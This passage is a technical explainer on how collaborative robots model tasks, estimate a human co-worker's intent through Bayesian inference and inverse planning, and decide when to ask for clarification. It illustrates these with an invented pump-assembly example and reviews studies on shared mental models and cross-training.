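# Detecting Mismatch Between a Robot's Task Model and a Human Co-worker's Intent, and Asking for Clarification

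## Background: how a robot and a person work on one task

A collaborative robot, or cobot, works in the same space as a person at the same time, with no fence between them. Factories use cobots to lift heavy parts, hold awkward ones and tighten screws, while people do the work that takes dexterity. Manufacturers sold more than 64,500 cobots in 2024, nearly 12% of all new industrial robots, according to industry figures in Plastech's *Automotive leads new installs*. The name is going out of formal use because the latest safety standards apply the word "collaborative" to an application (the robot with its tools, layout and job) and no longer to the machine, Manufacturing Dive reports.

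A robot that works with a person needs a task model, which describes the steps of the job, their order, the goal, and who does each step. The person has an intent, which is what they want to happen. It may concern the next action, the current subgoal, the overall goal, or a preference about how to get there. The task model and the intent usually agree. When they don't, the robot may hand over the wrong part or carry on with a step that should have stopped. The engineering problem is to detect a mismatch while the work is still going on, and to ask the person about it when the answer is worth the interruption.

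### Sharing a workspace, taking turns, working on one part

People and robots can work in the same space without working on the same task. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, gives the example of a worker who passes a mail delivery robot in a hallway. The worker and the robot have separate tasks, and the robot needs only a clear path.

Taking turns on one workpiece is harder for the robot. *Intelligent humanoids in manufacturing to address worker shortage and skill gaps* (2023) describes an assembly table where the robot lifts the heavy objects, the person does the dexterous tasks, and only one of them works at a time. The robot has to know when the person has finished and what state the workpiece is in. Working on one part at the same time is harder still. When a robot and a person lift and position a heavy object together, they must continuously adjust to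 each other, and neither can do the job alone.

Authors do not define the names for these arrangements ("coexistence", "cooperation" and "collaboration") precisely or uniformly, as *Human-machine Symbiosis* (2021) notes. EU-OSHA uses "coexistence" for a shared workspace without a shared task, while the International Federation of Robotics' *Collaborative Robots*, an infographic from the industry's trade body, uses it for separate workspaces without fences. EE World, a trade publication, defines collaboration by physical contact but later lists a contactless form of it. *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024) classes handing over parts, the most important task in what follows, as collaboration, whereas EU-OSHA classes a robot that prepares parts for an assembly worker as cooperation.

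*Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) usefully defines collaboration as a sequence of interdependent actions towards a shared goal. The more one party's next action depends on the other's, the more serious it is to be wrong about what the other is doing.

Most cobots today are used at the less demanding end of this range. EU-OSHA, drawing on the International Federation of Robotics, reports that in most current applications the person and the robot work side by side but do their tasks independently or in sequence. Methods for estimating intent therefore apply to a kind of work that is still uncommon in factories.

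### Avoiding a person and helping one

A robot can avoid hitting people without knowing what they want. In one common arrangement described by EU-OSHA, sensors track the worker's position and the robot stops whenever the gap between them falls below a safe distance. The control system calculates that distance from the relative speeds of worker and robot, the response times of the brakes and controls, and the accuracy of the sensors. The robot therefore stops in the same way whether someone reaches in to pick up a dropped screw or to adjust the workpiece. This is appropriate because a safety function should work even when the robot's task model is wrong.

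Even a robot that adapts closely to a person's movements may not need to infer the person's intent. The International Federation of Robotics' *Demystifying Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) gives the example of a robot that tilts its gripper to match the angle at which a worker presents a part, and ranks such real-time response as the most technically challenging kind of application. This robot only has to follow the worker's motion, because its job, taking the part, is already fixed.

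A robot that helps a person has to choose among several actions, and the right choice depends on what the person is trying to do. *Seamless Interaction Design with Coexistence and Cooperation Modes for Robust Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) presents an assembly robot with two modes. In one, the robot and worker do separate sub-tasks in a shared space. In the other, the robot follows the worker's guidance to recover from a failure. An algorithm tracks the worker's intention from the movements of both and switches between the modes. Distance alone is not enough to choose the mode, because a worker whose hand is close to the robot arm might be busy with something else, in which case the robot should keep clear, or might have come to guide the arm, in which case it should not move away.

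### An invented example: the pump station

Later sections also use the following invented example. A robot arm hands parts to a worker who assembles pumps. The worker seats a seal in the pump housing and then fits a cover over it. The robot's task model has these steps in the same order, so once the seal is in, the arm's next job is to fetch a cover.

On one pump the seal is damaged, and the worker notices and wants a replacement. The robot's designers allowed for the occasional bad seal, so the robot starts with a 90% probability that the worker wants the cover next and a 10% probability that the worker wants another seal. If it acts on the more likely option, it holds out a cover that the worker cannot use yet. Nobody gets hurt and every safety function works, because the robot delivers the wrong part slowly and at a proper distance. But the worker has to refuse the cover and get a seal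 some other way.

The two percentages are the robot's belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the worker's possible intents. The robot updates them with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. It multiplies each intent's old probability by the probability of seeing what it just saw if the worker had that intent, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. This shifts probability toward the intents that made the observation more likely.

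If the worker starts to prise the seal back out, probability moves from cover to seal, because people who want a new seal do this often and people who want the cover do it rarely. A glance at a tray that holds both parts is about as likely either way, so it leaves the belief almost unchanged. A lopsided starting belief takes strong evidence to overturn, and an intent that starts at zero probability stays there whatever the worker does. If the designers have misjudged how people behave when they want a new seal, the belief will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

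### The loop: predict, observe, compare, decide, revise

A robot that checks its task model against the person's behaviour goes round a loop of five steps.

1. It predicts what it should see next, given the task model and its current belief. At the pump station, that is a worker who leaves the seal alone and holds out a hand for the cover.
2. It observes what the worker does. The camera shows fingers under the edge of the seal.
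3. It compares the two. Removing the seal is improbable for a worker who is ready for the cover, so there is a conflict of some size to measure.
4. It decides whether to ask. A question costs the worker a moment's attention, and a wrong part costs time too. The robot can fetch the cover anyway, switch to a seal without asking, wait for more evidence, or ask.
5. It revises. The worker's answer, or the worker's next movement if the robot did not ask, changes the belief. Sometimes the task model itself has to change, for instance by gaining a step for replacing a bad seal.

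Misalignment is a difference between the robot's task model and the person's intent, whether or not anything has revealed it. It can arise at any point in the loop. In the example, it begins when the worker decides to replace the seal, before either hand has moved. An inconsistency is an observation that is improbable under the task model, such as the seal coming out again. It is evidence of misalignment but not proof, because the worker may only be straightening a twisted seal and still want the cover.

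The robot is uncertain when its probability is spread over several explanations it already considers, such as 50% for cover and 50% for seal. An instruction or gesture is ambiguous when it fits more than one action in the situation. For example, "Give me the other one", said with a nod towards a tray of covers and seals, is ambiguous.

These conditions often occur together but can occur separately. When the worker spots the damage, the robot is 90% sure of the cover. It is misaligned but not very uncertain, and it has had no inconsistency to detect. A robot that asks only when its probabilities are evenly spread would not ask here.

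### Early robot teammates

Robots have tracked a joint goal and requested help from a human partner since at least 2004, when Hoffman and Breazeal's *Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* described work with Leonardo, a humanoid robot at the MIT Media Lab. Their long-term aim was a robot that could do maintenance alongside astronauts. In the laboratory, Leonardo and a person switched three buttons on and off in a given order, as a stand-in for fastening bolts.

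The design came from theories of human teamwork, above all Joint Intention Theory. In this theory, which Cohen and Levesque developed, team members commit to a shared goal and to a mutual belief about its status. ("Belief" here means a shared understanding, not a set of probabilities.) A member who concludes that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant must tell the others. For example, if two people are carrying a table and one sees that it will not fit through the doorway, that person must tell the other.

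Leonardo's program represented each task as a tree. A task such as "buttons on and off" branched into sub-tasks and then single actions, with a goal at every level. Some goals were changes in the world, such as a button being lit. The robot checked whether such a goal was already met before acting, skipped the action if it was, and tried again if the action failed. Other goals were actions to perform once, regardless of the state of the world, such as touching a button.

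The program tracked goals rather than particular movements, so it did not matter who carried out a step. In Hoffman and Breazeal's sample session, the person presses the third button while Leonardo is still pressing the second. The robot looks at the third button, looks back at the person, nods, and treats the sub-task as complete.

Leonardo could follow a few spoken requests but could not speak, so it negotiated by gesture. It pointed to itself to offer to take the next step. The person could agree, claim the turn, or just do the step. If the person did not respond within a certain time, the robot took that as agreement and went ahead. Hoffman and Breazeal considered having the robot repeat the offer, but judged it more reasonable to proceed and be ready for the person to intervene. When the person moved a button out of reach, Leonardo looked at the button, then at the person, and held out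 its arms for help. When the person named a task it did not know, it shrugged and cocked its head to prompt the person to supply more information or correct a misunderstanding.

The robot already carried out much of the loop. It observed, compared the state of the buttons with its goals, and asked for help. But it asked because of its own limits, such as a button it could not reach or a task name it had never learned. Hoffman and Breazeal state that it could not detect when the person needed support, and they left that for future work. Their evidence is also thin by later standards. It consists of a demonstration and a sample session. User studies were still under way, with only preliminary signs that the gestures made the robot's internal state easier to read.

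Such a design would struggle at the pump station. If the goal of the first step is "seal in the housing", a damaged seal satisfies it as well as a sound one, so the robot would mark the step as done and offer the cover. The robot announces each of its steps before taking it, so the worker could refuse, which is a real protection. But the robot asks about every step and counts silence as a yes. Someone who assembles pumps all day would probably stop paying attention to the offers fairly soon, and the robot would then hand over the cover despite the damaged seal.

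Robots had asked people questions before Leonardo did. Hoffman and Breazeal cite a 2001 system by Fong, Thorpe and Baur for driving vehicles remotely, in which the robot could ask its operator about problems with the plan or things it could not make out. Hoffman and Breazeal objected that the system used the human as a remote source of information and not as a partner in the work. Later robots used speech as well as physical action in shared tasks. Chao and Thomaz, for example, built a system that let their humanoid, Simon, solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with a person, taking turns to move the pieces.

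Hoffman and Breazeal studied the timing of turns, but speech also matters for clarification. A shrug shows that something is missing but not what, and they expected that a voice would let Leonardo convey its state more precisely. Later work on spoken clarification uses that precision. A robot that can talk can ask the worker, "cover or new seal?", and use the answer to decide which part to pick up.

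## What a task model is and what it means to share one

The robot can use the answer "new seal" only if its task model has a step for replacing a seal or can add one. That depends on the model's form. Engineers use several forms, which differ mainly in how much they can represent about the worker.

### Fixed sequences and hierarchies

The simplest task model is a fixed sequence, like the seal-then-cover order at the pump station. The program moves on when a sensor confirms that a step is complete. The model includes the worker only as someone who completes steps, so it cannot represent a worker who wants anything other than the next step. If the worker pulls the seal out after the sensor has registered it, the robot still brings the cover. This does no harm when the work never varies, and the worker can learn the sequence in a minute and predict the robot perfectly.

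A hierarchical task network splits a goal into subtasks and each subtask into smaller ones, down to single actions. A subtask can have several methods, meaning alternative ways to get it done, each with conditions for its use. Leonardo's task tree was a simpler relative. For the pump, the network might look like this:

- Assemble the pump
  - Get a sound seal into the housing
    - Method 1: the worker seats the seal.
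    - Method 2, if the seal is damaged: the worker takes it out, the robot brings another, and the worker seats that one.
  - Close the housing
    - The robot brings a cover and the worker fits it.

When the worker starts to prise out the seal, the program can match this action to method 2, which means the seal subtask is still open and the cover is not needed yet. The network can represent intent at several levels, from the next action up to the overall goal. In its basic form it has no probabilities, so it cannot represent that one seal in ten is bad, or that this worker is fussier than most. It also contains only the methods that someone wrote down, so a worker who takes out a sound seal to clean the groove beneath it appears to be following method 2, and the robot brings a new seal that the worker doesn't need.

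### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds probabilities. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-robot cross-training*, used one as the task model for a robot that works with a person. It has four parts, given here with pump-station examples:

- States are the possible configurations of the work, such as "seal seated" or "housing empty".
- Actions are what the robot can do, such as fetch a cover, fetch a seal or wait.
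- Transition probabilities, written T(s, a, s′), give the chance that the work moves from state s to state s′ when the robot takes action a. If the robot waits while the seal is seated, there might be a 10% chance that the next state is "housing empty", because the worker has taken the seal out.
- Rewards, written R(s, a), give the immediate payoff the robot can expect from action a in state s. Suppose a part the worker can use earns 1 point and a part the worker refuses costs 1. With a 90% chance that the worker takes the cover, fetching it is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points.

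A standard algorithm uses these parts to compute a policy, which assigns an action to every state to maximize reward over time. Nikolaidis and Shah interpret the policy as the robot's role and the transition probabilities as the robot's knowledge of the person's role.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. If the worker has just rejected three seals from one tray, the fourth is probably bad too, but the model cannot use this unless the designer made "seals rejected so far" part of the state. A more serious limit is that the model represents the person only as randomness. The 10% records how often workers take the seal out but not why, so the model cannot distinguish a worker who has spotted a crack from one who likes to reseat every seal.

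Averaging over people also causes errors. Suppose half the workers run a fingertip round 90% of their seals before they want the cover, and the other half do this for only 20%. An MDP fitted to all of them predicts a 55% chance of a check, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

Designers can deal with this by adding a hidden variable for the worker's preference, with separate transition probabilities for each value. This turns the MDP into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an extension that Nikolaidis and Shah left to future work. The robot keeps a belief about the hidden variable, starting at 50% for each kind of worker. After watching a new worker check two seals in a row, it uses Bayes' rule to raise its belief in "checker" to about 95%, and it predicts a check on the next pump with a probability of about 87%. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation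 in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) treats inferring a person's type as an alternative to learning an individual model of each teammate. Inferring a type should need fewer observations, but the types have to fit the workers, and someone who checks only the seals from one supplier fits neither type here.

All these forms leave out whatever nobody thought to include. Leahy and Siu (2024), in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, point out that people bring unstated expectations to a task, mostly about how to do it. Someone fetching an object from a room with a sleeping baby moves quietly without being told. Similarly, a pump worker would expect the robot not to set a cover down on its machined face. Leahy and Siu propose that designers tabulate such expectations against the robot's components, but have not tested whether this helps.

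A robot can sometimes fill a gap by learning. In an example from Chai and Shah's *Collaborative Task Planning and Learning through Language Communication in a Human-Robot Team*, a person tells a robot to fill the kettle, and the robot replies that it does not know how. The person demonstrates at the sink. The robot compares the scene before and after, finds that the probability that the kettle has water has risen from 2% to 59%, and takes that change as part of what "fill" means.

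### What "shared" means

Psychologists took up the concept of shared mental models to explain why expert teams could often coordinate without needing to talk, as Cannon-Bowers and Salas had observed. Team members share a mental model when they understand the task and the team's roles similarly enough to anticipate one another. *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* (2019) adds that such a model lets members predict when a teammate will need help or information.

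People often confuse three properties that a team can have separately: similarity, accuracy and mutual knowledge. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) defines similarity as the degree to which the members' models match, and accuracy as the degree to which a model matches a correct one. Researchers usually use an expert's model as the correct one. Mutual knowledge is each member's knowledge of what the others' models contain. The definition of a shared mental model requires enough similarity and some mutual knowledge, but not accuracy.

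Suppose the manufacturer has redesigned the seal so that its lip must face down, and neither the worker nor the robot's programmers have heard. The robot presents each seal lip up, the worker seats it lip up, and every handover goes smoothly. The robot and the worker share a task model, but the model is wrong and the pumps leak. The worker does exactly what the robot predicts, so the robot cannot discover the error by comparing its predictions with the worker's behaviour, and someone has to test the pumps to find it.

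Suppose the robot's model lists the seal as a barrier against water, while the worker believes it is there to damp vibration. This difference doesn't change what either of them does, so each can still anticipate the other and the model counts as shared, but only for the situations the team actually meets. If the usual seals run out and the robot has to pick a substitute, it will look for a watertight one, while the worker will want a soft one.

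Mutual knowledge can be missing even when the other two properties are present. The worker's and the robot's task models may both correctly include removing a bad seal before the cover goes on. But if the worker does not know that the robot's model includes this step, the worker will reach across for a new seal just as the arm is bringing one.

Chai and Shah represent the person and the robot as each having a goal, a picture of the world, a domain model (which actions exist and what they do) and a plan. The two can differ in any of these, and a single score for "sharedness" would hide such differences.

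### Evidence from human teams

Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a PC flight-combat simulation. They distinguished taskwork models, which cover what the team has to do, from teamwork models, which cover how the members should work together. At the pump station, "seal before cover" belongs to the taskwork model and "the robot fetches replacements" to the teamwork model. Each student worked alone to compare pairs of concepts, and an algorithm turned the answers into networks. The researchers then measured how closely two teammates' networks agreed.

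Pairs whose models of either kind agreed more went on to work together better and perform better. How the pair worked together, called team process, fully accounted for the link between agreement and performance, as one would expect if shared models help by making teammates easier to anticipate.

Ten years later DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 65 studies of 3,738 teams. Their broad category, team cognition, covers how a team organises and distributes its knowledge. It correlated with performance at 0.38 after correction for measurement error, or about 14% of the variation in performance. The correlation was 0.31 for objective measures, such as a simulation score, and 0.44 for ratings by supervisors or the teams themselves. Raters may partly reward a team for looking well coordinated, so 0.31 seems the safer estimate. Team cohesion and behaviour together explained 11.6% of the variation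 in performance, and adding cognition raised this to 18.4%.

Across the pooled studies, performance correlated at 0.30 with the similarity of team members' models and at 0.34 with their accuracy, a difference too small to rank one above the other. Nikolaidis and Shah justify adapting a robot to each worker partly by citing an earlier finding that teams with similar models outperform teams with more accurate but less similar ones. The pooled correlations do not support that finding as a general rule.

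Transactive memory, in which members hold different knowledge and know who has what, had a stronger link with performance, at 0.44. But *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) updated the analysis and found a stronger link for similarity and accuracy together, so it would be unwise to design a robot around either ranking.

The kind of team also matters. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus classify assembly teams as "action teams", whose members must coordinate physical work. Similarity and accuracy together correlated with performance at 0.25 in action teams, compared with 0.40 in teams that mainly make decisions. *Conditioning team cognition* (2023), a later meta-analysis, concludes that team cognition matters most where a team's composition, leadership, structure or technology offers few substitutes for it. A factory has many possible substitutes.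 For example, a fixture that blocks the cover until a gauge has passed the seal would prevent the wrong handover whether or not anyone shared a model.

These correlations don't show that sharing a model makes a team better. Working well together may lead a team to develop a common model, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus describe cognition and behaviour as influencing each other. Experience could also produce both good performance and similar models.

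The correlation between shared models and team performance was nearly the same in experiments (0.35) as in other studies (0.36), which is some reassurance. But researchers cannot give a team a shared model directly. They have to train or brief the members, which also gives them practice and gets them used to each other. An experiment can therefore show that the training worked without showing that the shared model was the reason.

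### Cross-training a person and a robot

In cross-training, team members swap jobs for a while so that each learns what the other's job requires. Nikolaidis and Shah adapted it to a simple task in which a person places screws in three positions and a robot arm drills them. Some people prefer to place every screw first, while others want each one drilled before they place the next. The researchers recruited 36 people at MIT, asked them how they preferred to work, and deliberately started the robot with a policy that clearly differed from what each person preferred.

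Participants trained in a virtual environment and were randomly assigned to one of two methods. In the cross-training group, the person first placed screws while the robot drilled, and the program updated its transition probabilities from what the person did. They then swapped roles. While the person drilled, the program added a fixed bonus to the reward for each action the person chose in each state. It then computed a new policy, and the cycle began again. In the comparison group, the roles stayed the same. The person rated each robot action as good, neutral or bad, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm (one that learns from rewards) adjusted the policy.

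The robot estimates the transition probabilities by counting observations, and it treats the designers' starting estimate as a set of imaginary ones. Suppose the pump station's designers counted their 10% estimate as 50 imaginary pumps, 5 of them with a seal removed. If the worker then removed 4 seals in 10 real pumps, the new estimate would be 9 out of 60, or 15%. If they had used only 10 imaginary pumps, it would be 5 out of 20, or 25%. Designers who are too confident in the starting model will use too many imaginary observations, which makes the robot slow to learn.

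After training, the researchers asked the participants which drilling action they wanted at each stage. The robot's policy matched 96% of these choices in the cross-training group and 75% in the comparison group. They also computed the entropy rate, a measure of how unpredictable the person's next action is under the robot's model:

H = −Σ μ(s) Σ T(s, π(s), s′) log T(s, π(s), s′)

Here π(s) is the robot's action in state s, and μ(s) is how often the task is in that state. If the person is equally likely to do either of two things from a state, that state contributes 1 bit. A 90/10 split contributes 0.47 bits, and certainty contributes nothing. Among the 28 participants who kept the same preference throughout, entropy fell further in the cross-training group.

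The participants then did the job with the real robot. The researchers measured fluency only for the 20 who preferred to place the next screw while the robot drilled the previous one.

| Measure | Cross-training | Reward ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Person and robot moving at once | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
| Person idle | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |
| Robot idle | 4.61 s | 9.22 s |
| Agreement that the robot is trustworthy (1 to 5, all participants) | 4.05 | 3.00 |

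Nikolaidis and Shah report a 41% decrease in the person's idle time, but their averages give a 29% decrease. The comparison group waited 41% longer than the cross-trained group. Nikolaidis and Shah did not evaluate how long the task took, and they could not reliably compare training times, although cross-training seemed slightly slower.

These differences are large for a short training session, but their cause is unclear. People who took over the drilling showed the robot exactly what they wanted, while the comparison group could only approve or disapprove of what the robot happened to do. An ordinary demonstration, without swapping roles, might have worked as well, but the experiment had no group to test this. The 96% also measures only similarity, not accuracy, because any drilling order produced an acceptable result.

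At the pump station, cross-training would probably teach the robot when a worker likes to receive the cover. It would help less with damaged seals, since a few practice rounds might not include one. It might still help the robot notice when a worker changes their mind, because entropy differed between cross-trained participants who switched preference during training and those who did not. The journal version, *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015), discusses using the convergence measure to assess human errors.

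### Whether a robot has a mental model

Nikolaidis and Shah call their MDP a robot mental model. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus quote Rouse and Morris's older definition of mental models as mechanisms that let humans describe what a system is for, explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. Even if this definition is extended to robots, an MDP meets it only in part, because it can predict that 10% of workers will take the seal out but can't explain why they do. A task network does somewhat better, since it links the removal to the subtask of getting a sound seal into the housing.

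To work with a person, a robot may only need a structure that serves the same function as a mental model. The worker benefits if the robot brings the right part at the right moment, and the cross-training experiment does not depend on the robot understanding pumps or screws in any richer sense. The difference matters when something unforeseen happens. A human colleague who has never seen a cracked housing can work out that neither a seal nor a cover is any use, while an MDP without a state for cracked housings lacks the information to infer this. It is therefore clearer to call the robot's structure a task model and to keep "mental model" for the person. In this sense, a person and a robot share a model when their models lead to compatible expectations about who will do what.

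### When the person is wrong about the robot

The person also needs a model of the robot. Lim and Klein (2006) describe a proposal that effective teams share an understanding of their equipment as well as their procedures, and a robot is both equipment and teammate. People seem especially prone to error about what a humanoid robot can see. Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, has a horizontal field of view of 54.4 degrees, compared with a person's field of view of more than 180 degrees. But Pepper has two eyes where a person's would be, and people tend to assume that it sees what they would see.

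Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, tested ways to correct this. Their 41 participants wore headsets that overlay virtual objects on the real scene, and assembled a model aeroplane using parts and tools, some of which lay on a table in front of Pepper. When they needed an item, they asked Pepper for it if they thought the robot could see it, and otherwise said they would fetch it themselves. With no indicator, 66% guessed correctly. This rose to 85% with virtual eye sockets deepened to match the camera's angle, and to 95% with virtual blocks on the table at the edges of the robot's view.

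The improvement is less certain than these percentages suggest. Wang and colleagues compared each condition with random guessing (50%), but did not directly compare having indicators with having none. Only about half the participants saw the blocks on the table, and they always saw them after the other designs. Just one of these participants guessed wrong. All participants were aged 18 to 30. The study measured guesses, not how well anyone worked with the robot afterwards.

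The confidence results are still worrying. Participants who guessed wrong without an indicator rated their confidence at 5.57 out of 7, close to the average of 5.73 for everyone in that condition. Another design used panels running from the robot's head to the table to mark the edges of its view. Some participants mistook the panels for beams of vision and concluded that the robot could see things that were outside its view. Participants who guessed wrong with this design rated their confidence at 6.5.

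People this sure of a mistaken belief are unlikely to check it. At the pump station, a worker might hold up the damaged seal outside the camera's view and assume that the robot has seen it. The robot has no evidence of the damage, so it brings a cover, and the worker may well decide that the robot is faulty. The question "cover or new seal?" would settle what to do with this pump, but the worker would still be wrong about what the camera can see at the next pump.

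## What counts as intent and how a robot estimates it

Even a camera with a clear view of the damaged seal records only the seal, the worker's hands and their movements. The robot has to use these to infer what the worker wants, and the worker wants several things at once.

### Four levels of intent

People organise their behaviour in layers, with small goals that serve larger ones. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015) presents a method that infers the subgoals as well as the final goal. A robot co-worker may need to estimate intent at four levels:

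- The next movement is what the worker's body is about to do, such as reaching into the housing.
- The current subgoal is what the movement is for, such as getting a sound seal into the housing.
- The overall goal is what the whole job is for, here a finished pump.
- A standing preference is how the worker likes the job done on every pump, such as taking parts with the left hand.

Suppose the worker has just seated the seal and starts to move one hand back towards the housing. The robot correctly predicts that the hand will land on the seal. It infers that the worker is straightening a twisted seal, so it keeps the cover ready, but the worker is taking the seal out to replace it. The robot was right about the next movement and the overall goal of a working pump, but wrong about the subgoal, which determines the part to bring. A claim that a robot recognises intent with 90% accuracy therefore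 means little unless it specifies whether "intent" refers to the next movement, the subgoal or the overall goal.

Intent also differs from instructions, plans and motion predictions, which people often confuse with it. An instruction is what the person says or signals, and it can express the intent badly. A worker who says "cover" out of habit while looking at a cracked seal has given a clear instruction that doesn't match what they want. A plan is the series of steps someone means to take to reach a goal. Two workers who both want a new seal may have different plans if one means to take the old seal out at once and the other means to wait for the new one to arrive. A motion prediction estimates where the person's hand will be in the next second or so, and it can be accurate even if the robot can't tell why the person is moving it.

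Researchers define intent in different ways. *Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants* (Saborío, Vinci and colleagues, 2025) defines an intention as a possible goal, subgoal or future action, and excludes whatever the person is already doing. *HumanCOIN* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of people handling objects, uses "intent" for any task-relevant state between perceiving and acting, including how hard someone expects to have to grip.

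### Inverse planning

Inverse planning infers a person's goal from their actions by looking for the goal that would have made those actions sensible. It reverses ordinary planning, which starts from a goal and looks for actions that reach it. People also seem to infer each other's goals this way. According to *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed in 2009 that an inverse planning model could accurately predict people's guesses about someone else's goal.

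To do this, the robot needs the probability of each action under each goal. If it assumed a perfectly rational worker, one wasted movement would rule out the true goal for good. Real workers fumble and change hands, so most models assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose good actions and sometimes choose worse ones. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) writes the choice rule in essentially this form:

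P(a | s, g) = exp(−β C(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(−β C(s, a′, g))

Here C(s, a, g) is the estimated cost, for example in seconds, of reaching goal g from state s if the person starts with action a. The sum runs over every action a′ that the person could take. Lower-cost actions are more likely than higher-cost ones, but no action is impossible. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly cost affects the person's choice. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always picking the lowest-cost action.

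Suppose the worker at the pump station can either reach back towards the seal or hold out a hand for the cover. If the worker wants a new seal, holding out a hand first wastes 2 seconds. If the worker wants the cover, reaching back wastes 3.1 seconds. With β at 0.7 per second, the rule gives a probability of reaching back of 0.8 for a worker who wants a new seal and 0.1 for a worker who wants the cover.

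The robot starts with 10% on "seal" and 90% on "cover". When the worker reaches back, it multiplies:

- New seal: 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08
- Cover: 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.09

The two products add up to 0.17, so the probability that the person wants a new seal is 0.08 / 0.17, or 47%. The reach is eight times as likely from someone who wants a new seal, but "cover" is still slightly more likely overall because it was much more likely before the reach. A robot that acts on the more likely intent would still fetch the cover.

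The result depends heavily on β. The costs and the starting belief are the same in every row below.

| β (per second) | Belief in "seal" after one reach |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.35 | 23% |
| 0.7 | 47% |
| 1.4 | 89% |

If designers overestimate how efficiently people work, the robot will infer too much from each movement. A robot can also become overconfident by counting the same evidence more than once. If it treats three successive camera frames of a single reach as independent observations, the probability it assigns to "seal" rises to 98%.

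The rule allows for random slips but not for systematic mistakes, as *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) acknowledges. The next section discusses systematic mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues loosened the rule's assumption in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) by modelling a person who replans along the way. Their program could infer goals even when the person backtracked or failed, and it did so better than methods based on the standard rule.

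### A fast method based on distance and heading

Inverse planning has to estimate the cost of reaching every candidate goal, which is a lot of computation for a robot that must react while a hand is moving. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, replace the planner with two quantities that a robot can measure directly, namely how far the person is from each target and whether the person is heading towards it. Their robot is a drone that shares a set of tasks with a person. A separate part of the system plans spoken questions, but the motion module works silently. At each update it does the following:

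1. It lists the unfinished tasks and sets the probability of finished ones to zero.
2. For each remaining task it measures the distance d in metres, and the cosine c of the angle between the person's direction of travel and the direction of the task. The cosine is 1 for someone heading straight there and −1 for someone heading directly away. If the person is barely moving, the module ignores heading.
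3. It gives each task the score exp(−0.3d + c).
4. It mixes these scores with its previous belief, using a smoothing weight for the new scores, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.
5. It considers a new target for the drone only if the most likely task has a probability of at least 50% and the drone is not already close to an unfinished target. Otherwise the drone carries on as before.

If the person seems to be heading for a task that also needs the drone, the drone goes there too and waits up to 5 seconds if it arrives first. If either of them could do the task alone, the drone leaves it to the person and takes the nearest other task of that kind.

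Suppose two tasks remain, and the person is walking straight towards one that is 2 metres ahead and directly away from one that is 1 metre behind. The scores are exp(0.4) = 1.49 and exp(−1.3) = 0.27, which on their own would give the task ahead a probability of 85%. If the drone's earlier belief in that task was 20% and the smoothing weight is 0.2 (an invented value), the belief rises to 40% after one update and 53% after two, which is enough to switch. In the physical test the module ran 100 times a second, so a weight of 0.2 would smooth out little, and filtering out brief detours would require a much smaller weight.

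The score resembles the noisily rational rule, with distance and heading in place of cost, but the module averages its evidence, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies it. In this example, the belief cannot rise above 85% unless the person's position or heading changes, however many frames of the same walk the module processes. Averaging keeps the drone from becoming overconfident, as a robot would if it counted one reach three times. It also means that the percentages are not strictly probabilities and that designers have to tune the 50% threshold.

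Fang and colleagues tested the module in a room 12 metres by 6, where the drone worked with a ground vehicle that a person drove by remote control. The module gave the person's true target an average probability of 74.3% and ranked that target highest in 95.0% of cases. The pair finished in 20.59 seconds on average, 25.4% less than the 27.61 seconds they took when the drone went to the nearest unfinished task.

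That baseline is weak because it ignores the person. The faster times reflect both the rules for dividing up the work and the estimate of intent, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Fang and colleagues defined the true target as whichever task the person completed next, so if a person set off for one task and then changed their mind, the drone's estimate of the first task would count as an error. In simulation, where two operators deliberately behaved ambiguously in some cases, the top-ranked task was right in 70.7% of those cases and 90.6% of the others.

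The method would need changes at a workbench. With these settings, moving a tray 10 centimetres closer raises its score by only 3%. Heading helps little if the seals and covers lie side by side. Neither distance nor heading can distinguish straightening a seal from removing it, because the hand goes to the same place in both cases. The module estimates which target someone is going to, and that is enough when each target has only one possible purpose.

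### Acting in order to find out

In active intention recognition, a robot watches a person and also chooses some of its actions to learn about them. Saborío and colleagues built such a system around a POMDP, the kind of model with hidden variables described in the previous section. A worker assembles one of two types of insect hotel, a small wooden shelter, from colour-coded parts, only some of which fit both types. If parts are missing from the worker's table, the robot has to fetch them from storage without being told which type the worker is building.

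The robot can look at the table again or deliver a part. It loses 0.5 points for each look and 10 points for delivering a part without enough information, the same as for twenty looks. It earns 2 points for delivering a needed part at the right time. Before each action, its planner simulates many possible continuations, including what the worker might do next, and picks the action with the highest expected total.

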